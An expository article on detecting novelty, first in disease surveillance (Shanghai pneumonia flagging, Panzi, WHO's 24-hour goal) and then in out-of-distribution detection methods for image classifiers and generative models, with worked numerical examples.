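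This design addresses several of the old category's weaknesses. It combines records from over 400 institutions, so it can connect patients whose doctors have never spoken, as the CDC's drug service did by accident in 1981. The family label also fits the couple whom Zhang Jixian treated, though it would have fitted their son less well, since he had no symptoms and had a scan only because Zhang insisted. But records contain only what somebody thought to ask about or test for. In the Anhui study, 20% of patients reported recent animal contact to interviewers, but for 94% of patients the medical records did not mention whether they had had any.

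From October 2025 to September 2026 the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged about 1,700 of them. Investigators ruled out unexplained pneumonia in every one. The flag rate is

$$\frac{1{,}700}{220{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

or one case in about 130. That comes to roughly five a day for the whole city, which is manageable. The 2004 definition was much broader: in a study of six Chinese hospitals that Xiang and Havers's team cite, it fitted 29% of pneumonia cases. At that rate, Shanghai would have had about 64,000 patients to investigate.

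The low flag rate is good evidence that the system is practical to run, but zero confirmed cases cannot show whether it would catch a new disease. Shanghai may have had no cases of a new disease that year, in which case the system's true positive rate is undefined, or it may have had a few that the system missed, in which case the rate is zero. The published figures fit both possibilities because investigators checked only the 1,700 flagged cases, not the other 218,000.

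A program that chose 1,700 files at random could easily have produced the same result. If ten of the 220,000 patients had had a new disease, the random program would have had about a 93% chance of missing all ten, and its operators would then also have reported that they had ruled out every flagged case. Because no outbreak became visible in Shanghai, there was probably no fast-spreading new disease there, but this is not evidence that the system would have found one early.

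A better test would run the system on old records with known answers, such as those from Wuhan in December 2019, or on the first patients of a past bird flu outbreak with their diagnoses removed. Even that would probably overstate how well the system detects new diseases, because the people who chose the labels knew about SARS, bird flu and COVID-19, and Chen Xin, the head of Shanghai's disease control centre, told Liu that the next major outbreak would most likely be respiratory too. AIDS would have been harder to detect, because the five Los Angeles men had an identified germ and no known link to each other. If an identified germ is enough to exclude a case, investigators would have excluded all five.

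### Panzi: a mystery illness that was not new

Ruling out known causes can also take much longer than it does in Shanghai. In late 2024 health workers in Panzi, a remote district in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, saw a rise in deaths among patients with fever, headache, cough and body aches. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 406 cases and 31 deaths between 24 October and 5 December and described the disease as undiagnosed. More than half of the patients were children under five. News outlets around the world reported a mystery disease, sometimes calling it "disease X", a placeholder name for a future epidemic with an unknown cause.

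Samples had to go from Panzi to the capital, Kinshasa, about two days away by road. Tests found malaria in many patients, along with common respiratory viruses such as influenza, rhinoviruses and the COVID-19 virus. On 27 December, four weeks after local officials raised the alarm, WHO concluded that these infections, made worse by malnutrition, had probably caused the deaths.

"Undiagnosed" had mostly meant that nobody had yet run the tests. A system that searched the news for words such as "mystery" and "unexplained" would have flagged Panzi in 2024 as readily as Wuhan in 2019, because news reports described the two outbreaks in almost the same words. Only laboratory results could distinguish them. The alarm was still worth raising, because the children needed treatment for malaria and malnutrition whether or not the disease was new.

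### Detection within 24 hours

In October, WHO (2026) launched a strategy that aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand emerging health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. The plan includes support for genetic sequencing and a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources. According to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026), the system uses AI to scan thousands of public sources every day, and more than 125 countries use it. Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office says detection now takes two days instead of seven, according to ICT&amp;health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026).

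Language models can further speed up the reading of outbreak reports. In August 2026 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, a notice about exploratory research in which AI helped combine scattered information on outbreaks faster than manual review. The centre's longer July report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes using several models together to extract facts from ProMED posts and WHO bulletins, because any one model can be unreliable. The report lists invented facts and slow adaptation to new knowledge among the models' weaknesses. Slow adaptation is a particular concern with a new disease, which is missing from what the models learned. Like HealthMap in 2019, these models also start from reports that people have already written.

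Whether 24 hours is realistic depends on the starting point. Worobey's reconstruction dates the first human infection with the COVID-19 virus to around 18 November 2019, and that person may never have felt ill. No hospital record or news report could have revealed the infection the next day. Counting from the first hospital admissions on 10 December, it took 17 days for a laboratory to tell a doctor that the virus was new. Most of that time passed before anyone sent the deliveryman's sample, and sequencing took two or three days. Faster software would help most after a doctor has ordered an unusual test or written down an unusual observation. Understanding the threat took longer. The government confirmed human-to-human transmission 24 days after Vision Medicals' telephone call.

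## An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier: how detection methods work

The warning systems in Wuhan and Shanghai drew on records that people had written. A detection method for an image classifier has less to work with, usually one picture and the numbers that a trained network computes from it. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs. For a photograph of a real dog it computes a logit of 6 for "cat" and 10 for "dog". For an airplane it computes 1 and 5. In both cases "dog" leads by 4, so softmax gives both pictures the same probability:

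$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{1}+e^{5}} = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{6}+e^{10}} \approx 98.2\%$$

A detection method has to find some other number that differs between the two pictures. The choice of method depends on what the user can access. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into those that work on a finished classifier, those that change its training, and those built on large pretrained models. A hospital that buys a classifier and sees only its probabilities can use very few of these methods.

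Papers in this field usually report a figure called FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then measure the share of new pictures it also accepts. A lower share is better. The name is confusing because it treats familiar pictures as the positives, and "miss rate" would be clearer. If new pictures are treated as the positives instead, the miss rate is 100% minus the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

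### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the top probability itself, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

$$S(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

The detector flags a picture if this score falls below a threshold, as in Chow's reject rule. It needs only the classifier's output. It assumes that the classifier won't strongly favor any one category when shown something new, which is false for the airplane.

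Hendrycks and Gimpel knew the probabilities were misleading if taken literally. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. But real digits usually scored higher, so the top probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. The method can therefore work with badly inflated probabilities, as long as new things rank below familiar ones. Ranking was harder when the new material resembled the old. For newsgroup posts on five topics left out of training, the AUROC was only 75%.

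*Learning and the Unknown* sums up the difference between ambiguity and novelty in four words: "uncertain is not unknown".

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but altered both the formula and the picture. They called the combination ODIN. The change to the formula is to divide every logit $f_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature:

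$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. With only two categories this cannot help, because the score still depends only on the gap between the two logits. At $T = 1000$ the scores for the dog and the airplane both drop from 98.2% to 50.1%.

With three categories, temperature can change which picture scores higher. Suppose the classifier also has a frog category, and its logits for cat, dog and frog are 8, 10 and 0 for a real dog and 1, 5 and 1 for the airplane. At $T = 1$ the dog scores 88.1% and the airplane 96.5%, because the dog's second-highest logit is closer to its top logit than the airplane's is. At $T = 10$ the dog scores 45.7% and the airplane 42.7%. At high temperatures the score depends mostly on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 6 for the dog and 4 for the airplane. Liang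 and colleagues found that this average gap tends to be larger for familiar pictures.

ODIN also changes each pixel very slightly, in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the effect of each pixel on the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. The classifier then processes the altered picture. For a small step, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar pictures, so the step could separate the dog from the airplane even with two categories. If it widened the dog's gap from 4 to 6 but the airplane's only from 4 to 4.5, the dog's ordinary softmax score would become 99.8% and the airplane's 98.9%.

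In one test, Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested it on new pictures from a different collection. ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. When they instead trained a classifier on 80 categories of a similar collection and tested it on the 20 they had left out, ODIN only cut the miss rate from 84% to 81%.

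ODIN needs access to the network's gradients and, in its original form, a sample of new things. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 pictures from each collection they later tested on. They report that the choice of tuning pictures hardly matters, but someone watching for an unknown disease has no such pictures. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for a sample by choosing the step size without outliers.

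### Energy

Softmax throws away the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. At a temperature of 1, the energy of a picture is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula. For the two pictures,

$$E(\text{airplane}) = -\log(e^{1}+e^{5}) \approx -5.02, \qquad E(\text{dog}) = -\log(e^{6}+e^{10}) \approx -10.02$$

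Lower energy means a more familiar input, so a threshold of −7.5 would accept the dog, with an energy of −10.02, and flag the airplane, with an energy of −5.02. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, which gives −5.02 + 5 for the airplane and −10.02 + 10 for the dog. Both equal −0.02 because adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy, so the top softmax probability can't separate the two images.

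This works only because the airplane's logits happen to be low. If the airplane had produced 6 and 10, its energy would also have been −10.02, and the formula does not prevent this. A foggy photograph of a real dog might also produce 1 and 5, and the detector would then wrongly flag it.

Training gives some reason to expect low logits for new things. Each training step on a dog photograph raises the "dog" logit and lowers the "cat" logit. Once "dog" is ahead, it dominates the sum, so the energy of that photograph falls. Training does not directly lower the energy of pictures unlike any in the training set, though they may share features with pictures that are in it. Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how likely such a picture is to occur. A density can be defined from the energy, but ordinary classifier training does not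 fit that density to the pictures. It rewards only telling cats from dogs, and adding the same constant to both logits leaves the training loss unchanged.

In an example from their paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of new pictures, using energy lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, but the average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six. Energy mainly helped at the strict threshold that the miss rate uses. The method needs a trained model's logits and some familiar pictures to set the threshold, but no outliers or other training data.

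Many newer methods adjust the network's internal values before computing the energy. New pictures sometimes produce a few abnormally large values, which inflate the logits and make the picture look familiar. A method called ReAct caps them. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, also use information that the network normally discards. Just before its last layer, a typical image network reduces each of its internal maps of the picture to an average. Catalyst instead takes a statistic such as each map's maximum $m_i$, caps it at $c$, adds up the results and multiplies the negative energy by the sum:

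$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_i \min(m_i(x),\, c)\Big) \times \big(-E(x)\big)$$

If the sum were 2 for the dog and 1 for the airplane, the dog's score would rise from 10.02 to 20.04, while the airplane's would stay at 5.02. The method relies on new pictures producing weaker or less varied responses in these maps, and it would make detection worse if the airplane produced stronger ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

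Before computing logits, a network reduces the picture to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Two pictures can have the same logits but very different features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a picture's features $f(x)$ lie from the average features $\mu_c$ of each category $c$:

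$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary within a category, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category.

Suppose there are two features, with the average cat at (2, 2) and the average dog at (8, 2). Within each category, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. A real dog at (10, 2) and an airplane at (8, 4) are both 2 units from the average dog in a straight line. Measured in standard deviations, however, the dog is 1 away and the airplane is 4 away, so their squared distances are 1 and 16.

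Cats and dogs both average 2 on the second feature, so a classifier has no reason to use it to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues' method starts from the fact that if each category's features follow a bell curve with the same covariance, the category probabilities have exactly the softmax form. In this example, these probabilities would give the airplane a 98.9% chance of being a dog, the same as a perfectly average dog, because the airplane is unusual only in the second feature, which cancels out of the comparison.

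The method needs a trained model, its features and the labelled training data. It assumes that the familiar categories form bell-shaped clouds and that new things fall outside them. Lee and colleagues reported that, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and a collection of scenes as the new data, it detected 90.9% of new pictures, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. Such results required more than the distance formula. In another test, with house numbers as the new pictures, the distance alone detected 54.5%, compared with 86.6% for ODIN. Detection reached 96.4% only after the researchers added an ODIN-style change to the pixels and combined distances from several layers of the network.

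Once people have identified and labeled some airplanes, the system can add the category without retraining the network, by computing the airplanes' average features and updating the covariance.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the bell-curve assumption and found that the features of each category failed a standard statistical test of it. Their method drops the assumption and compares a new picture directly with the stored training pictures. It first scales every feature list to length 1, giving $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training picture:

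$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10, they used $k = 50$. A larger $k$ protects against stray training pictures. If one training photograph showed a dog beside an airplane, it might be the airplane's nearest neighbour, but it would be only one of the 50. After scaling, the distance depends only on the angle between two feature lists. If the dog's fiftieth neighbour is 10 degrees away and the airplane's is 40 degrees away, the distances are 0.17 and 0.68.

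The system has to keep the features of the training pictures, but modern search software can compare a new picture with a very large set of them in milliseconds. Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. The method assumes that the network places new things away from familiar ones, and how far away depends on training. Scaling the features also matters, because Sun and colleagues found that distances between an ordinary classifier's raw features did not work well.

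On CIFAR-10, with the same trained network, the average miss rate was 29% for nearest neighbours, 38% for both energy and Mahalanobis distance, and 58% for the top softmax probability. Mahalanobis distance was erratic, missing 9% of house numbers but 84% of pictures of places, compared with 28% and 48% for nearest neighbours. Contrastive training, which pulls pictures of the same category together in feature space, reduced the nearest-neighbour average to 11%.

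### Open space risk and OpenMax

Softmax can give a picture a high "dog" probability however far it is from any dog in the training data, because the probability approaches 100% as the "dog" logit rises and the "cat" logit stays the same. The energy score has the same flaw, since logits of 50 and 100 would make a picture score as more familiar than any real dog.

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal definition. Open space is the region far from all training examples. Open space risk is the share of everything a classifier would call a dog that lies in open space:

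$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_{\mathcal{O}}} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier outputs "dog" and 0 elsewhere, $\mathcal{O}$ is the open space, and $S_{\mathcal{O}}$ is a large ball that contains the open space and the training examples of dogs.

Suppose a single feature describes each picture and the training dogs lie between 6 and 10. One classifier labels every value above 5 as "dog". Over a range from −95 to 105, that covers 100 units, 96 of them outside the training dogs' range, so its open space risk is 96%. A classifier that labels only values between 5 and 11 as "dog" has a risk of 2 in 6, or 33%. Extending the range in both directions raises the first classifier's risk towards 100% but doesn't change the second's. A classifier could reduce its risk to zero by accepting nothing beyond its training examples, but it would then be useless,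 so open-set recognition has to balance open space risk against ordinary errors.

The definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. Bendale and Boult chose the space of logits for OpenMax, an early open-set method for deep networks. OpenMax replaces softmax with a version that includes an "unknown" category:

1. For each category, average the logits of the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
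2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from its category's average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new picture, read off the curve the probability $F_j(d_j)$ that distance $d_j$ is too large for category $j$.
4. Move a matching share of each leading category's logit $v_j$ to the unknown category, and apply softmax to the result.

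In symbols, with a weight $w_j$ that is largest for the top category and zero outside the top ten,

$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}, \qquad \hat v_j = v_j\,(1 - w_j F_j(d_j)), \qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_j v_j\, w_j F_j(d_j)$$

where $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ set the position and shape of the curve. The algorithm printed in the paper has the exponential term the wrong way round, which would leave distant pictures unchanged. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.

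Suppose the average dog has logits of 6 for cat and 10 for dog. The airplane, at (1, 5), is about 7.1 units away. If the curve gives that distance a 90% probability of being too large, and OpenMax applies the full weight to "dog" only, then 4.5 of the airplane's 5 "dog" points move to "unknown". The logits become 4.5 for unknown, 1 for cat and 0.5 for dog, and softmax gives "unknown" 95.4%. A dog exactly at the average loses no points, so its probability of being a dog stays at 98.2%.

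OpenMax needs a trained model and its training data, and Bendale and Boult also used some sample outliers to choose the settings. It assumes that new things produce an unusual pattern of logits. This is reasonable with a thousand categories, because a real hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, while a picture that only superficially resembles one may not. With two categories, there is little pattern to check. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits. An airplane whose logits landed near (6, 10) would be accepted as familiar, and they acknowledge that close variants of known categories often are.

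OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than softmax with its best threshold, in a test of 80,000 that included 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 made to fool networks. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) later dropped the category averages and distances, fitted the curves directly to the logits, and reported better results than OpenMax.

### Training with sample outliers

Another approach is to show the classifier things that are neither cats nor dogs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did not add an "other" category. They trained the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known categories when it saw an outlier $x'$:

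$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on known pictures, where $y$ is the right label. The second is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For an outlier that gets 98.2% "dog" and 1.8% "cat", the second term is 2.02. At 50% each, it would be 0.69. After such training, an airplane should get about 50% for each class, and the top softmax probability becomes a useful score for detecting outliers.

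Equal probabilities do not require low logits, however. An airplane with logits (10, 10) satisfies the training objective perfectly, but its energy is −10.69, lower than the dog's. Liu, Owens and colleagues therefore use a different penalty when they want to detect by energy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

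With margins of −9 for known pictures and −3 for outliers, the dog at −10.02 gets no penalty, while an outlier at −5.02 gets a penalty of about 4.1. Training then raises the outlier's energy, so the separation in the worked example is partly deliberate.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, the average miss rate was 33% for energy without outliers, 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy training. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million web pictures, from which they had removed everything that appeared in CIFAR. A collection of that size probably contained scenes and objects much like those in the tests, so these figures are weaker evidence of how well the methods detect things nobody has photographed.

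The method needs a retrainable model, the original training data and a set of outliers. It also assumes that learning to reject these outliers will help the system reject the new things it later encounters. Whether this assumption holds depends on the task. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random photographs of everyday objects were not very informative outliers for finding subtle manufacturing defects. A scratched screw looks far more like a good screw than like a bicycle. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods with access to outliers generally perform better but are sensitive to which outliers the designers choose.

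### Matching pictures to words

The vision-language model CLIP converts a picture into a vector $v$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector $t$. It compares them by the cosine of the angle between them, and a softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

A user can take the top probability as a score without training anything. Suppose the airplane has a similarity of 0.18 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", and $\tau$ is 0.01. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 88%. For a real dog with similarities of 0.22 and 0.28, it gives 99.8%. The airplane's score is lower but still high, because the softmax makes the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" add up to 100%.

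Negative labels give it somewhere. A method called NegLabel takes a large number of words from a language database, keeps those far in meaning from the known categories, and computes the share of the total that goes to the known ones:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

If "airplane" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.29, the known categories' share falls to about 0.01%. If the labels included "helicopter" instead, with a similarity of 0.25, the share would still fall below 1%. But if the only negative label were "guitar", with a similarity of 0.17, the share would be 96% and the method would treat the airplane as familiar.

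NegLabel needs a pretrained vision-language model, the names of the known categories and a word list, but no training pictures or sample outliers. It relies on the language already having a word for the new thing, or for something that looks more like it than any known category does. This is a safe assumption for airplanes. CLIP was almost certainly trained on thousands of pictures of them, so the airplane is new only in the sense that it isn't one of the two labels. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the whole group of methods, noting that the "unknown" categories are often unseen as pictures but known as text. For a species or a disease that nobody has named, the closest word may well be one of the known categories.

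Other methods obtain their negatives differently. CLIPN learns a "no" version of the text prompts from known pictures. EOE uses questions such as "Which three categories look like a horse?" so that the negatives include categories easily confused with the known ones. These softmax-based scores do not carry over to every vision-language model. Miyai and colleagues note that SigLIP instead uses a sigmoid function, which scores each label separately, so the scores need not sum to one.

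### Results in 2026

Hassan and colleagues reran several of the older methods on the same networks. The table shows the methods' averages over collections of mostly unrelated pictures, for one network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. ASH and SCALE, like ReAct, modify the network's internal values.

| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 miss rate | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet miss rate |
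|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 91.3% | 58.3% | 82.8% | 64.8% |
| ODIN | 95.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% | 56.5% |
| Energy | 94.2% | 35.5% | 87.1% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 95.2% | 29.8% | 93.3% | 30.8% |
| ASH | 96.0% | 21.0% | 95.1% | 22.8% |
| SCALE | 96.2% | 21.1% | 95.3% | 21.9% |
| Catalyst with ReAct | 97.6% | 13.2% | 95.9% | 17.6% |

The original energy score is no longer competitive on ImageNet, but most of the stronger methods in the table still use it as their last step. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) also applies energy to CLIP, a vision-language model. Its method keeps a frozen copy of CLIP beside one adapted to the known categories, adds up the image-text similarities from both copies, and computes the energy of the total. A new picture that misleads the adapted copy will then look familiar only if it also matches the known labels in the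 frozen copy. The method uses no outliers or negative labels.

It averaged an AUROC of 95.7% with ImageNet as the known data and four collections of clearly different pictures as the unfamiliar data, compared with the 94.2% reported in the NegLabel paper. NegLabel missed only 2% of pictures of plants but 44% of pictures of textures, perhaps because a word list has many nouns for plants and few precise ones for surfaces.

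All these averages come from pictures that are fairly easy to tell from the known ones. Tamang and colleagues also tested their method on three collections whose categories resemble those of ImageNet. It had the best results in their comparison, but its AUROC fell to about 89% and its miss rate rose from 19% to 41%, reaching 59% on the hardest collection. Hassan and colleagues found that Catalyst improved little on SCALE when the new pictures resembled the familiar ones, probably because the network computes similar features for both.

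## When detection fails: the house-number experiment and what followed

Most detectors struggle with new pictures that resemble familiar ones, but the field's best-known failure involves pictures that no person would confuse. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Generative models learn how likely each possible picture is instead of learning to sort pictures into categories. When the researchers gave Glow photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, it assigned them a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on.

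This was surprising because a generative model seems to have the information a classifier lacks. A classifier learns only $P(y \mid x)$, how likely each label is for a given picture, whereas a generative model estimates $P(x)$, how likely the picture itself is. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should refuse to classify any input with a low likelihood under such a model, and the idea still had supporters in 2017. The result was also surprising because none of the pictures Glow generates after training on CIFAR-10 look like house numbers.

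Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to store each of a picture's 3,072 colour values when the model is used to compress it. A lower figure means a more likely picture. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training averaged 3.46, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number is about $2^{3300}$ times as likely under the model as a typical photograph.

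Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow made no difference. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

In the house-number experiment, a detector that flags unlikely pictures does far worse than guessing: Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 8.3%. Flagging the likeliest pictures instead would raise the AUROC to 91.7%, but the detector would then accept random noise as familiar, whereas the original rule separates noise perfectly from photographs.

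### Simple pictures get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with similar average colours but less variation. Suppose a model describes each colour value with a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which matches the training data exactly. The log-likelihood of a value $x$ is then $-x^2/8$ plus a constant. Without the constant, the average log-likelihood is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for new data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. The new data therefore gets a higher likelihood on average, even though the model is perfect.

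The researchers' calculation is approximate and applies to a simplified version of Glow, but it implies that making a picture greyer, which moves its pixel values towards the middle, should raise its likelihood. When they tested this, the likelihood rose.

Serrà and colleagues described the same pattern in terms of complexity. They compressed pictures with ordinary software such as PNG and found that smaller files went with higher likelihoods, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their repair subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's figure, both in bits per dimension:

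$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode a picture minus the number a general-purpose compressor needs. A higher score means a more novel picture. If a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 1.9 with the compressor, it scores 0.5. A photograph that takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 with the compressor scores −1, so the house number is rated as more novel.

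The correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. For CIFAR-100, whose categories are closer to those of CIFAR-10, the corrected AUROC was only 73.6%, and it was 53.5% with a different generative model. The correction therefore fixes the house-number error but is much less useful for telling one kind of animal from another.

### The likeliest picture may never occur

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues offered another explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, but it comes up only once in about three trillion attempts. The result usually has about 75 heads because there are vastly more sequences of that kind. Statisticians call those sequences the typical set. House numbers might likewise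 have a high likelihood and still lie outside the typical set of CIFAR-10.

Their test therefore flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ pictures, it compares the average negative log-likelihood with the training average $\hat H$:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\,\right| > \varepsilon$$

At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures in each. For a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped so closely that no threshold could separate them. Batch testing also works poorly when novel inputs are rare. If 10 of 100,000 inputs are new, a batch of ten will almost never contain more than one.

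Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rejected the typical-set explanation. It assumes that the true source of CIFAR-10 could produce a house number, which they find implausible however many pictures one draws. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, because replacing one of the 75-heads sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable.

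They blame errors in the model instead, and show that very small errors are enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely photographs and 100 possible house numbers, which should have a probability of zero. If the model wrongly gives the house numbers 0.01% of the total probability, each one gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each photograph has. The model would still generate a house number only once in 10,000 attempts, so neither its pictures nor its average likelihood would reveal the problem.

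Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test their assumption that the two sources never overlap. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had argued that the failures are not clear evidence of badly calibrated models. However, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give known outliers low likelihoods and found that its likelihoods for familiar pictures could stay high, so equally good models without the fault exist, but ordinary training does not find them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson give a plausible reason in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), where they found that models of Glow's type learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Many of those relations are the same in pictures of trucks and house numbers.

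### Likely compared with what?

Even a perfect estimate of $P(x)$ would not settle whether a picture is new. If new things have a base rate $\pi$ and a distribution $q(x)$, and familiar things have a distribution $p(x)$, then

$$P(\text{new} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

A generative model estimates only $p$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar data centred on 0 and one for new data centred on 2. A model correctly centred on 0 gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives about 92%, because it ranks larger numbers as more novel, and in this example the new numbers are usually larger than the familiar ones.

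In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik therefore defend comparing two likelihoods as the principled method rather than a patch. Serrà and colleagues' score makes this comparison, with the compressor standing in for $q$. The score's success depends on how well that substitute matches the new things that turn up.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the earlier fixes for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. Its method instead compares likelihoods from many points inside the model and, like the typicality test, works on batches of inputs.

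### Impossibility proofs and their premises

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no score computed from a single input can beat guessing against every possible unknown. For example, a score might depend only on a point's distance from the centre of a round cloud of familiar points. An unknown source could produce points at the same distances but all along one line. Their scores would have the same distribution as those of familiar points, so the detector would flag both equally often. A similar construction works against nearly any score.

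The proof assumes that the unknowns can be anything. In the example, the familiar source could also have produced any of the new points. The result does not rule out a detector that works well on a specified group of unknowns, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should say which unknowns they mean.

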